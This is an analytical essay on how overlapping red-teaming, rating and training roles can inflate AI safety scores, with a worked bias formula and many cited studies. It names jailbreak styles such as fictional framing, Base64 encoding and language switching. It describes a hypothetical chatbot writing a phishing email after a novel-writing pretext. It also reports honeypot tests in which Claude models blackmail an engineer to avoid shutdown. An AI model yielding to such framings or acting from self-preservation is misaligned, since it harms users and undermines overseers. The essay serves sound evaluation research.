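# When the people who attack AI systems also grade and train them: role overlap in safety evaluation

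## Red teaming, rating and golden sets, and how one team comes to do all three

Red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US armed forces of the 1960s, where a red team stood in for the Soviet Union and a blue team for the United States. Computer security adopted the idea, and AI developers borrowed it from that field. Most of their red teamers now attack large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, and most of the attacks are text.

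After a red teamer finds an attack that seems to work, someone has to judge whether it really did, someone has to keep it for future tests, and someone has to write the examples that teach the model to do better. Role overlap means that the same people, team or model do two or more of these jobs. It matters because published safety figures come from this work. If a team uses the attacks it knows both to train a model and to test it, the team may report a good score even though other people's attacks still work on the model.

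### One attack, from first draft to training data

In a hypothetical case, a developer forbids its chatbot to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. Mara, a red teamer, asks for one directly, and the chatbot refuses. She then says that she is writing a novel about a man who robs bank customers, and that she needs the full text of his phishing email for chapter nine. The chatbot says that phishing is illegal but writes the email anyway.

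An attack style is a family of attacks that share a method or manner of wording. Mara's trick uses the fictional frame style. Other red teamers encode the request, for example in Base64, spread it over several innocent-looking messages, or switch languages mid-sentence.

The next step is rating, which means judging the output against written criteria. Those criteria depend on the threat model, the term CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses for a description of the system, its vulnerabilities and the situations in which they might arise. Mara has to decide whether a warning followed by compliance counts as a failure, and whether it still counts if the email is so clumsy that nobody would click. She decides that it does, marks it "unsafe, high severity" and moves on. A colleague could have rated it blind, without knowing who wrote the attack, which model answered or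 what result the team hoped for, but Mara knows all three.

A team with thousands of answers to rate will often use a model judge, an AI model that rates another model's outputs. CSET examined 18 software tools that run tests directly on a model and found that over half included AI scorers, while none explicitly supported human scoring. A model judge still needs instructions, which somebody like Mara may well have written.

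Suppose a red team tries 200 attacks and rates 30 as successful. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that the rater judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour, is 30/200, or 15%. Both numbers depend on the team, because it chose which attacks to try and judged which ones succeeded.

The team agrees on a label for the chapter-nine prompt and adds both to the golden set, a collection of test items with agreed reference labels. To score a model, the team runs the stored prompt on the next version and checks the new answer against the behaviour it wants, here a refusal or a scene without a usable email. To check raters, it stores the prompt with the old answer and the label "unsafe", then puts the prompt and answer, known as a gold item, into a rater's ordinary queue. Voxel51, a vendor of data software, lists both uses in its definition of a gold set. Masakhane, a community that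 works on African language technology, advises project leaders to insert gold items unannounced and to consider removing raters who keep getting them wrong. This works well as long as the gold label is right, but if Mara wrote the label and misjudged the case, the project may lose the one rater who judged it correctly.

Finally, somebody writes the answer that the chatbot should have given, and the prompt and answer together become a training example. One example has little effect on a model, so the team adds variants in which the novelist is replaced by a screenwriter, a playwright or a designer of detective games. After training on these, the next version refuses the chapter nine prompt in the golden set, and the attack success rate drops to 2%. The model may now recognise phishing requests however they are disguised, or it may only have learned to refuse people who say they are writing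 fiction. To find out, the developer needs a held-out set, meaning test items that nobody who trains the model may see or use. Mara's golden set does not qualify, even if the chapter nine prompt itself never went into training, because she wrote both that prompt and the variants that did.

OpenAI has described much of this cycle in its own work. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) reports that the company's outside testers contribute mainly by writing prompts and evaluating the outputs, and that the prompts can then seed automated tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, GPT-4 helped both to write the test and to grade it. OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand the testers' prompts into a larger synthetic set, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the language model in front of the image generator had refused or adequately rewritten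 the forbidden requests. On the training side, OpenAI shipped a newly trained model for its browser agent, Atlas, after automated red teaming found a new class of prompt injections (hostile instructions placed in material that an AI agent reads).

By July 2026, OpenAI was using a single attacker both to train a model and to test it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents a model that the company trained to break other models. GPT-Red wrote prompt injections for the training of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI then reported that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured success rates in environments held out from training, but the attacker was the same. GPT-Red's attacks work across many scenarios. In one test it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red teamers. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it is weak at attacks that unfold over several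 exchanges and has limited ability with images, so the 0.05% figure is poor evidence of how well GPT-5.6 Sol resists those kinds of attack.

### Who does the work

Job advertisements show which duties employers think belong together. They are only a rough guide to how the work is divided, because an employer lists everything a recruit might do and the recruit may do only some of it.

Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI labs, offers a contract job called *AI Safety Red Teamer* at $70 to $84 an hour. The contractor will "design adversarial prompts", "evaluate model robustness" in fields such as cyber and biosecurity, "contribute to safety benchmarking and red-teaming reports" and "collaborate with AI researchers to improve model alignment". These duties include attacking and rating, and some part in making tests and repairing the model. Mercor does not mention golden labels or training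 examples, and "collaborate" could mean anything from drafting data to joining a call.

OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* for cyber, a staff position, will "design and run rigorous evaluations", test models by hand, and "distinguish benchmark or policy failures from behavior that creates meaningful real-world risk". One person may therefore build the test, attack the model and judge the result. The specialist also recommends fixes to other teams, but the duties do not include writing training data.

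The fullest overlap is at Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses. Cohere's *Data Annotation Specialist, Generalist* (2026) is a part-time role that pays 30 Canadian dollars an hour. Its duties include ranking outputs, work under the heading "stress-test and break models", helping to design the grading rubrics, and writing prompts and responses "to build training and evaluation datasets". It is unclear whether any one contractor does all of this to the same material. Cohere's *Data Annotation Specialist, Safety* (2026) also labels outputs and writes adversarial test cases. Handshake's *AI Red Teamer (LLM Generalist)* (2026) attacks models, scores the responses, and helps develop the harm categories used in the scoring. At xAI, a tutor for the Grok model assesses its outputs, writes exemplary reasoning and constructs red-team prompts.

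Sometimes the overlap is in the product. On its sales page *Frontier Alignment*, the data supplier Appen offers attack libraries alongside human ratings of harmfulness, and advertises the ratings as the data developers need to improve safety training. Terac's *Red-Team Safety Evaluations* is one dataset for sale "both as attack data and as a graded safety evaluation". A second expert reviews every item, which should catch labeling errors but doesn't stop a customer from training on the dataset and then using it as a release test.

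Other organisations split the work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a split at Microsoft in which the AI red team only identifies risks, product teams develop the fixes, and partner teams run the standard safety benchmarks. Google also has separate red teams. Auditors call this separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can both commit and hide an error or fraud. A team too small for that can use a compensating control, which is a substitute check such as review or rotation. One example is OpenTrain's *Red-Teaming Quality Assurance Lead* (2026), who is paid $100 an hour to review other contributors' attack prompts and risk classifications. Some makers of safety-critical software go further and use independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which the people who check the software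 are technically, managerially and financially separate from its developers.

### What people who make attack data told interviewers

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, presented at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They listed 107 candidates from public repositories and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, stars and citations. Twelve participants had created datasets and ten had reused them, so the study is good evidence on how public attack datasets are made. It is weak evidence on what happens inside AI companies, because fifteen participants were PhD students and only three came from industry.

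People who reused a dataset mostly adopted its definition of harm, and they also inherited its repetitiveness. One participant said that BeaverTails, a popular set with more than 100 harmful actions, consists largely of the same actions in different words, and another made a similar complaint about AdvBench, a standard set for testing attacks. People who started from scratch relied on their own sense of what mattered. For example, one team collecting prompts about social stigmas kept those that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Nineteen of the 22 participants worked on single-message attacks. None had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming.

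When these participants evaluated a model, they decided whether its answers to their own attack data were harmful, and so whether their technique had succeeded. (The attackers in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study also rated their own attacks.) One participant read through outputs looking for patterns and then wrote the instructions for a model judge. Another ran three automatic evaluators side by side, including one he had built. Eight used some human evaluation, in several cases by students or colleagues. Most participants reported no particular criteria for choosing raters.

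Interviews cannot establish whether the participants rated their own attacks too favorably, but the participants did find it hard to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Some answers open with a refusal and then supply the harmful part anyway, and some "bomb instructions" are fiction that would hurt nobody. Such cases leave a lot to the rater's discretion, and a researcher with a method to publish has a reason to count them as successes.

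### Why teams combine the roles

The best reason for one team to do all three jobs is that few people can do them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found model judges adequate for spotting hate speech but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, where only subject experts can rate an answer accurately. Someone who knows enough to ask a dangerous question about toxins is often one of the few people who can tell whether the answer would work. Ahmad and colleagues expect the work to require more expertise as models improve.

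Speed matters too, but a fast feedback loop does not require a single team. The UK's AI Security Institute, which is separate from OpenAI, tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute attacked, OpenAI strengthened the defences, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI calls this rapid feedback loop central to the work.

Secrecy is another reason one team may do all three jobs. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, can hasten its misuse. Every extra rater is one more person who knows it. Outside testers also see models before release, and some have their own research or business interests.

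Ahmad and colleagues describe human red teaming as expensive and recommend turning its results into repeatable tests to get more value from the money spent. Having a second rater spend five minutes on each of 10,000 answers would take 833 hours and cost roughly $64,000 at the middle of Mercor's pay range. A large developer can afford this, but most university labs can't. One of the CHI participants had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, and having a second rater review them all at the same rate would cost nearly $13 million.

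The same people take on several duties because qualified experts are scarce and the material is secret. Developers also reuse the same prompts for several purposes to save money and time. This reuse looks easier to fix, since a developer can commission new prompts more readily than it can find a second virologist it trusts with the material.

### The question to settle

When a team with overlapping roles reports a low attack success rate, it is unclear how much of the result comes from the model's resistance to attack and how much from a test made of attack styles the team already knew. Three separate problems could distort the figure.

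A team can have shared blind spots even when everyone acts in good faith. If nobody on the team thinks of attacks that build up over ten messages, the attacks, the golden set and the training data will all lack them, and the score will seem to cover everything. Outsiders can have blind spots too. Feffer and colleagues describe testers who, short of time, kept returning to one area of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there.

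Self-interest can bias results in either direction. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, an outsourced red teamer recalled that furious leaders had ordered the attacks to stop: "They want the blue team to win." Leaders who want the blue team, the defending side, to win would push the attack success rate down. A tester whose pay or publication depends on breaking the model has the opposite motive, and may count a feeble answer from the model as a successful attack.

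Test material can also leak into training even when a different team handles each job. A shared folder is enough, as is a dataset that one department buys for testing and another buys for training. The model is then tested on questions it was trained to answer, so its score rises whether or not it has become safer.

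## How the overlap can bias a safety score

A red team can rate every answer honestly and still report a failure rate several times lower than the real one. This happens when the attacks it knows fill both the training data and the golden set. The size of the error depends on what share of the test is familiar attacks and how well the training carries over to unfamiliar ones.

### Known and unknown attack styles

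Take all the attacks that a chatbot will meet in use, and sort them by whether the team that supplies its training data knows the style. Let w be the share of these real attacks in known styles, and v the share of the golden set in known styles. People write tests from what they know, so v will usually be larger than w. It can fall short of 100% because the golden set may include a few prompts from user complaints or public datasets, in styles the team has never studied. Finally, let f_k be the chatbot's failure rate on attacks in known styles, and f_u its failure rate on the rest. Then:

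true failure rate = w × f_k + (1 − w) × f_u

measured failure rate = v × f_k + (1 − v) × f_u

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 60% of real attacks use known styles, compared with 95% of attacks in the golden set. Before training, the chatbot fails on 30% of attacks, whether or not their style is known. The golden set therefore gives the correct failure rate of 30%, even though it overrepresents known styles.

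Now the team uses its own attacks to train the chatbot. The failure rate drops to 2% on known styles but only to 24% on unknown styles, because little of the training carries over. The measured rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 24% = 3.1%, and the true rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 24% = 10.8%. The developer will report that training removed 90% of the failures, when it removed 64%.

Subtracting one formula from the other gives the bias:

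true rate − measured rate = (v − w) × (f_u − f_k)

In the example, the bias is 0.35 × 22 points, or 7.7 points. The first bracket describes the test, and the second describes what training did to the chatbot. Before training, the second bracket was zero, so there was no bias. The golden set is no longer a fair test, even though its items haven't changed, because the people who wrote it also supplied the training data.

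The table repeats the calculation for some other cases, with 60% of real attacks in known styles throughout.

| Case | Failure on known styles | Failure on unknown styles | Share of golden set in known styles | Measured rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| After training | 2% | 24% | 95% | 3.1% | 10.8% |
| After training, golden set from a second team with similar knowledge | 2% | 24% | 90% | 4.2% | 10.8% |
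| After training, golden set with the same mix as real attacks | 2% | 24% | 60% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| After training that works equally well on every style | 2% | 2% | 95% | 2% | 2% |

Having a second team write the golden set may do very little to correct the score. People who work apart can think alike, much as programmers in separate teams often make the same errors. If the second team has read the same papers and practised on the same public datasets, perhaps 90% of its items will also be in styles that the first team knows. The measured rate then rises from 3.1% to 4.2%, which is still less than half the true rate. A separate team may be worth having because it has less to gain from a good score. In this example, though, correcting the figure would take a different mix of attacks, whoever writes them.

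Nobody knows exactly what share of real attacks, w, use known styles, and that share will change because attackers give up on what no longer works. If w fell from 60% to 20% after the training, the true failure rate would be 19.6%, while the failure rate on the golden set would still be 3.1%.

The calculation doesn't account for overlap between styles, raters' mistakes, or the fact that some failures do far more harm than others. It can also understate the bias, because it assumes that the chatbot does as badly on a golden item as on a stranger's attack in the same style. If the training examples are close variants of the golden items, as they were in the case of the novelist and the phishing email, the chatbot will do better on the golden items and the measured failure rate will drop further.

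*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, just as a poll of a thousand voters estimates the opinion of a country. To know what the rate estimates, a team has to specify a threat model with three parts: what counts as a success, how the harmful requests of interest are distributed, and what constraints, resources and information the attackers have. Without these, comparing two rates may be as meaningless as comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another. In the example above, w comes from the threat model and v from the sample. If a developer publishes 3.1% without saying which attacks the number represents, readers have to guess w.

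A bigger golden set does not correct this bias. With 1,000 items, the 3.1% estimate has a sampling error of about plus or minus 1.1 points. With 10,000 items, it shrinks to 0.3 points, so the developer becomes more confident in an estimate that is still 7.7 points too low.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at the security company APIsec, calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, provided that the prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. More generally, the strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how much more likely a safe model is to produce that result than an unsafe one.

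In the example, training may have worked on every style, so that the chatbot fails on 2% of all attacks, or only on the known styles, so that it still fails on 24% of attacks in other styles. Zero failures on twenty prompts in unknown styles is about 160 times more likely in the first case than in the second. Zero failures on twenty golden-set prompts is only 1.25 times more likely. For telling these cases apart, one prompt in an unknown style is worth about 22 from the golden set. The team can't write such prompts by itself because it doesn't know the styles.

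### Training on near-copies of the test

This matters only if training lowers failure rates more on familiar material than on unfamiliar material. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a direct test of this in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in a set of fictional honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

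The researchers first trained against the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios structured like the test's, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The failure rate fell only to 15%. When they improved the transcripts so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and then to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

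On those honeypots alone, the problem would have seemed solved. But Kutasov and colleagues report that this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated audit that they had kept out of training. They saw something similar in a released model. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. (The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

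In a different dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the conversations look little like the honeypots. With 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material, Kutasov and colleagues matched the result they had got from 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model also did best overall on the audit. The dataset worked partly because it differed from the test, but also because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. When the researchers left out that step, the failure rate went back up to 19%.

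The near-copies lowered f_k but did little to lower f_u, while the advice conversations lowered both, so a gap between familiar and unfamiliar tests is avoidable at least sometimes. Two features of the experiment limit what a red team can learn from it. The honeypots tempt a model to misbehave on its own, with no human attacker involved. Anthropic also wrote the training data, the honeypots and the audit, so the audit reflected the company's own ideas about what can go wrong, even though it was held out from training. Kutasov and colleagues also think training directly on the problem is sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak.

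OpenAI had less success with training material that differed from the tests. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an extra training stage in which a model reads documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. The documents clearly affected results on tests close to their content. On chat tests, models that had read about good behaviour did about as well as those that had read about bad behaviour, and on tests of AI agents neither differed from a model that had skipped the stage. Anthropic, by contrast, used documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs to cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The two companies used different documents and different tests, so it is hard to say why their results differed. A developer that wants to claim its training carries over to different tests will have to measure this for its own method.

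Comparisons across existing tests are easier to run but harder to interpret. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models on separate categories of harm, and the best category in its safety alignment tests beat the worst by 16.8 points on average. The paper suggests that the cause may be overfitting, meaning that the models have learned the scenarios in their training data but not the general rule behind them. That may be right, but some categories are harder than others, and there will be a gap between the best and worst categories whenever the scores are not all equal.

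*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) comes closer to comparing known with unknown attacks. Young tested ten safety filters, programs that screen a request before it reaches the main model, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The filters' developers might have used the public prompts in training. The filter with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young takes this 57-point drop as a sign that the filter's training data included public test data.

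Much of that fall could come from a difference in the share of harmless prompts, which a filter should let through. They made up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that let everything through would score 38.5% on the public prompts and 6.9% on the new ones, a gap of about 32 points that has nothing to do with familiarity. The new prompts also differ in kind from the public ones and may be harder. The smallest gap was 6.5 points, for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, so the new prompts did not lower every filter's score equally. But a small gap doesn't mean a filter is good, because a filter that does badly on both sets will also have a small gap.

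### Unfamiliar authors

Two people who use the same trick will word it differently, and a language model can learn to recognise a writer's habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether this inflates scores. The paper is old and does not concern safety, but it makes the relevant comparison by separating the people who write the test from those who write the training data.

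"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" tests BERT, a small language model from 2018, on three datasets written by paid crowdworkers. For OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 multiple-choice questions based on scientific facts. For CommonsenseQA, 132 people wrote about 11,000 questions on everyday knowledge. MNLI has about 400,000 pairs of sentences from 380 people, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

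Geva and colleagues added the identity of each question's writer to BERT's input. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%, even though knowing who wrote a question shouldn't help answer it. From the text alone, BERT was also good at identifying the most prolific writers in CommonsenseQA and the one person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, but bad at identifying the writers in MNLI.

The researchers then kept some writers' questions out of the training data and tested BERT on them. For comparison, they split the same dataset at random, so that the same people had written both parts. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower than with the random split for all five groups tested, each made up of five occasional writers, by 12 to 23 points. In CommonsenseQA it was lower for two groups out of five, by 6 and 10 points, and in MNLI the largest fall was under 5 points. The 23-point fall comes from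 a group that had written only about 44 questions, so its exact size means little, but the fall across all five OpenBookQA groups is harder to attribute to chance.

An unfamiliar writer might also ask harder questions. To tell the two explanations apart, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of one writer's questions into the training data, and removed other examples to keep its size the same. If the questions were only hard, seeing some in training should not help much with the rest. But in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most prolific writers. In MNLI it hardly changed, which suggests that the differences there came mostly from difficulty. This check covered only prolific writers, while the steepest falls had come from occasional ones, so it does not show how much of the 23 points was due to unfamiliarity.

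MNLI may have avoided this problem because it is large and no single writer dominates it. A golden set of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts written by a handful of red teamers looks more like OpenBookQA. But today's models were trained on far more text than BERT was, and may depend less on one person's wording. The 2019 figures are a good reason to repeat the test on a current model, but they aren't enough to predict the result.

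AI models also have recognisable habits, which matter when the same model writes training examples and judges the answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 to answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained smaller "student" models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

The favouritism score compares how often a judge picks its own student with the two judges' average rate for that student. If one judge picks its student 60% of the time and the other picks the same student 40% of the time, the average is 50%, and the first judge's score is 20% because 60 is 20% more than 50. Li and colleagues average this score over both students in a contest. The result was between 16% and 28% in four of six comparisons and close to zero in the other two, both between GPT-4o and Llama. Favouritism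 also grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the judge.

These contests measured general quality and used models from 2024, so the percentages do not transfer to safety ratings. But a safety team might use a similar set-up, in which one model writes the refusals for training and later judges whether the trained model refuses well enough. This favouritism would bias the score even if the golden set had the same mix of attacks as real life, and the calculation with w and v leaves it out.

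### What attack data teaches

Developers train on attacks because each successful one exposes a real weakness and may therefore teach a model more than an ordinary example would. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a randomised trial. Crowdworkers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. One group tried to write questions that a model called BERT would get wrong, another tried to do the same with a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without trying to fool a model. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, and those trying to fool a model earned 15 cents more for each question that did.

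Kaushik and colleagues then trained several models on equal amounts of each kind of question. Models trained on questions written to fool a model usually did better on other test sets of that kind. For example, when the model RoBERTa was trained on questions that had fooled BERT instead of on ordinary ones, its share of exactly correct answers was 6 to 10 percentage points higher on three earlier adversarial test sets.

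On 12 other question sets, the result was usually the reverse. When the researchers trained BERT, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of the sets, and on six of them the advantage was more than ten points. Adversarial training often gave better results on DROP, one of the 12, whose makers had also collected their questions by trying to beat a model.

For a red team this is partly good news. Other researchers had collected the three earlier adversarial sets, one of them by attacking a quite different model, so some of what the models learned carried over to other people's attacks. The losses came on ordinary questions, which is a reason to worry about side effects more than about unknown attack styles.

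The trial also offers a clue to how a team's attacks become narrow. Among 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, only 50 began with "when", compared with 148 among the same number of ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates, and that workers noticed this and moved on to other subjects. The bonus was enough to make them specialise without being told to. A red team that gets credit for successful attacks has a similar reason to keep using whatever works.

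Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, replied that one round of attacks is too few. If a developer retrains the model after each round, old attacks stop working and attackers have to find new ones, so many rounds should cover most of the model's weaknesses. The researchers ran 20 rounds. In each round, crowdworkers wrote 550 statements based on ten paragraphs, and the model had to classify whether each statement followed from its paragraph, the same kind of task as in MNLI. One group of workers faced a model that the researchers updated after every round, another faced a model that never changed, and a third worked without a model.

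Different people wrote the final test. Three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs, without trying to fool any model. The ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but by round 20 the updated-model group's data did, leading to 26% fewer errors than the ordinary data. That group's examples were also more varied. Each cost about twice as much to collect, but Wallace and colleagues judged them worth the money.

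In the calculation, repeated rounds raise w because they turn unknown styles into known ones. This benefit fits the practice of the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI, which alternated attacks and repairs. But after 20 rounds, the best model still got 15.6% of the specialists' statements wrong, compared with 6.8% for people. None of the extra data helped on two test sets with other source texts, where the models from all three groups did about as well as the starting model.

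The workers' success rate against the updated model fell over the 20 rounds. That could mean that the model had improved or that the attackers were running out of ideas. The only way to tell is to use a test that the attackers did not write, and Wallace and colleagues had one.

### Tests aimed at one model

The overlap can also make a model seem less safe than it is. Red teams tend to keep the attacks that work, so before any training a golden set may over-represent the model's particular weaknesses. Suppose a chatbot fails on 40% of attacks in the styles the team has been refining against it and on 20% of the others. With the same w and v as before, the golden set gives a failure rate of 39%, while the true rate is 32%.

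Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this effect with 18 language models. They used each model in turn to remove easy items from four existing test sets. To do this, they trained many weak classifiers on the model's internal representation of the text and dropped the items that these classifiers usually got right. They then scored all 18 models on the remaining items.

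The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But filtering most disadvantaged the model used as the filter. Nearly every model lost several places in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and none gained. The order of the other models also shifted with the choice of filter. Part of this shift was probably noise, since scores on the hardest sets were so close that a few items could change a model's rank. The filters also tended to keep items on which human raters had disagreed, so some of the remaining "hard" items may just have had doubtful labels.

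Filtering a test by computer differs from having people write attacks, but Phang and colleagues also looked at two human-written sets and saw signs of the same bias. In the later rounds of one set, RoBERTa, the model the writers had been trying to fool, scored well below chance, while most other models scored about at chance. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because they had only two target models to examine. They advise against judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model it targets.

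A developer can't tell whether its chatbot is safer than a competitor's by testing both on a golden set that its red team built from attacks that worked on its own chatbot. The comparison is unfair to the developer's chatbot at first, and to the competitor's once the developer has trained its chatbot on those attacks.

Research on image recognition provides an unusually clear record of what happens when outsiders repeat a developer's own tests. An image classifier can mislabel a picture after a change too slight for a person to notice. Researchers who propose a defence against such changes normally attack it themselves and report how well it held up. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested 13 of these defences, all from leading conferences, and got round every one. The original researchers had generally tried to design attacks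 against their own defences, so they had not been careless. Young cites later work in which attackers who adapted their methods to leading language models succeeded almost every time.

The 13 defences were not a random sample, and Tramèr and colleagues were experienced at breaking defences, so their success may owe as much to skill as to independence. In practice it is hard to have one without the other, because people who have spent months making a defence work have had less time to practise breaking other people's.

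### Choosing a model with a test instead of training on it

A developer that keeps its golden set out of training can still use it to choose between models, which damages the test much less than training on it would. Suppose the developer has many ideas for making a safe model, 10% of which work, and a test that passes 90% of safe models and fails 90% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 candidates, 9 of the 10 safe models pass, and so do 9 of the 90 unsafe ones. A candidate that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being safe.

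Now suppose the laboratory trains every candidate until it passes. If a bad model can learn to pass without becoming good, all 100 candidates will pass. The test will no longer help the laboratory tell good models from bad ones, and the chance that a given candidate is good will be back to 10%.

The objection to this argument is that training on a test may also turn some bad models into good ones. The odds that a passing model is good are the odds before the test, multiplied by the pass rate of good models and divided by the pass rate of bad ones. In the first case, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and good models pass 9 times as often as bad ones, so a passing model has even odds of being good. Training on the test may improve the odds before the test, but it may also make the pass rates equal, so that passing no longer helps distinguish good models from bad ones. The laboratory would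 then do better to train on the test than to save it if training made 60% of the candidates good, but worse if it made only 30% good, because saving the test gives a passing model a 50% chance of being good.

Experiments can show which of these happens, and Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence. Training on near-copies of the honeypots lowered the measured failure rate without improving the audit results, so the honeypots stopped being a useful test and little was gained in return. Training on advice conversations improved both measures, and the honeypots remained useful as a test because the conversations looked so unlike them.

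Choosing between candidates has limits. In the example, only 18 candidates in 100 pass, so the laboratory would need five or six complete training runs, on average, to get one that does. Its ideas may also succeed or fail together, because the same people thought of them. After many failures in a row, the laboratory should suspect that none of its ideas works and that the first candidate to pass did so by luck.

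The argument also depends on the test being right 90% of the time. A golden set full of familiar attacks can lead a developer to choose the wrong model even if nobody has trained on it. For example, one candidate model might fail on 2% of attacks in known styles and 24% of the rest, while another supplier's model fails on 4% and 8%. If 95% of the golden set is in known styles, the first model has a measured failure rate of 3.1% and the second 4.2%, so the developer releases the first. But if only 60% of real attacks are in known styles, the first model's real failure rate is 10.8% and the second's is 5.6%.

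## What research on internal controls says about splitting duties

Accountants worried about overlapping roles long before AI developers did. They usually advise dividing every transaction into four duties: authorising it, holding the money or goods, recording it in the books, and reconciling the books with an outside record such as a bank statement.

### A fraud that one clerk can hide

Daniel, a hypothetical clerk, does all four jobs at a small firm. He invents an office repair company, approves its invoice for £4,800, sends the money to an account he controls and records it as maintenance. At the end of the month, he compares the ledger with the bank statement. Both show £4,800 going to the same supplier, so they match.

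The firm then hires Priya to authorise and reconcile payments. Daniel can still send the money and record it, but at the end of the month Priya will find a payment she never approved. He can hide the fraud only if she helps him or doesn't look.

Priya could still defraud the firm by approving a fake invoice. Daniel would pay it in good faith, and she would do the reconciliation. To prevent this, Daniel should pay only when someone other than Priya has confirmed that the repairs took place. A second person adds little protection if everything he sees comes from the first. A rater who reads only the attacker's summary of a chatbot's answer has the same problem.

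David Clark and David Wilson turned these habits into rules for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that armies mostly care about who can read a secret, while businesses care more about who can change a record. Under their rules, staff can change important data only through approved programs that keep the books consistent, for example by matching every debit with a credit. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data, and someone has to certify that this list separates duties properly. Whoever certifies a program may not run it.

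Such programs can ensure that the books agree with each other, but not that the goods in the ledger are in the warehouse. Clark and Wilson relied on people for that. If different employees order the goods, record their arrival, record the invoice and authorise the payment, the books should match reality unless some of the employees conspire. A golden set needs both kinds of protection, because software can confirm that nobody has changed a label since the team agreed on it, but a person has to judge whether "unsafe" was the right label.

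Static separation of duties fixes each employee's role, so someone who authorises payments never sends any. Dynamic separation lets an employee do both jobs, but never on the same payment. Nash and Poland describe a dynamic policy from real commerce that the US government's standard security mechanisms could not enforce on their own. They also examine a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separates duties sensibly but does not meet Clark and Wilson's rules. An organisation can therefore have good controls without following those rules exactly.

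In a red team of three, static separation might mean that one person only rates. With dynamic separation, all three can attack and rate, as long as nobody rates their own attacks. This makes better use of scarce experts, but it requires a reliable record of who wrote each attack. If a colleague changes the novelist in Mara's phishing prompt to a screenwriter, the record must still list Mara as an author, or she may be assigned to rate the new version.

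### Pay, advocates and collusion

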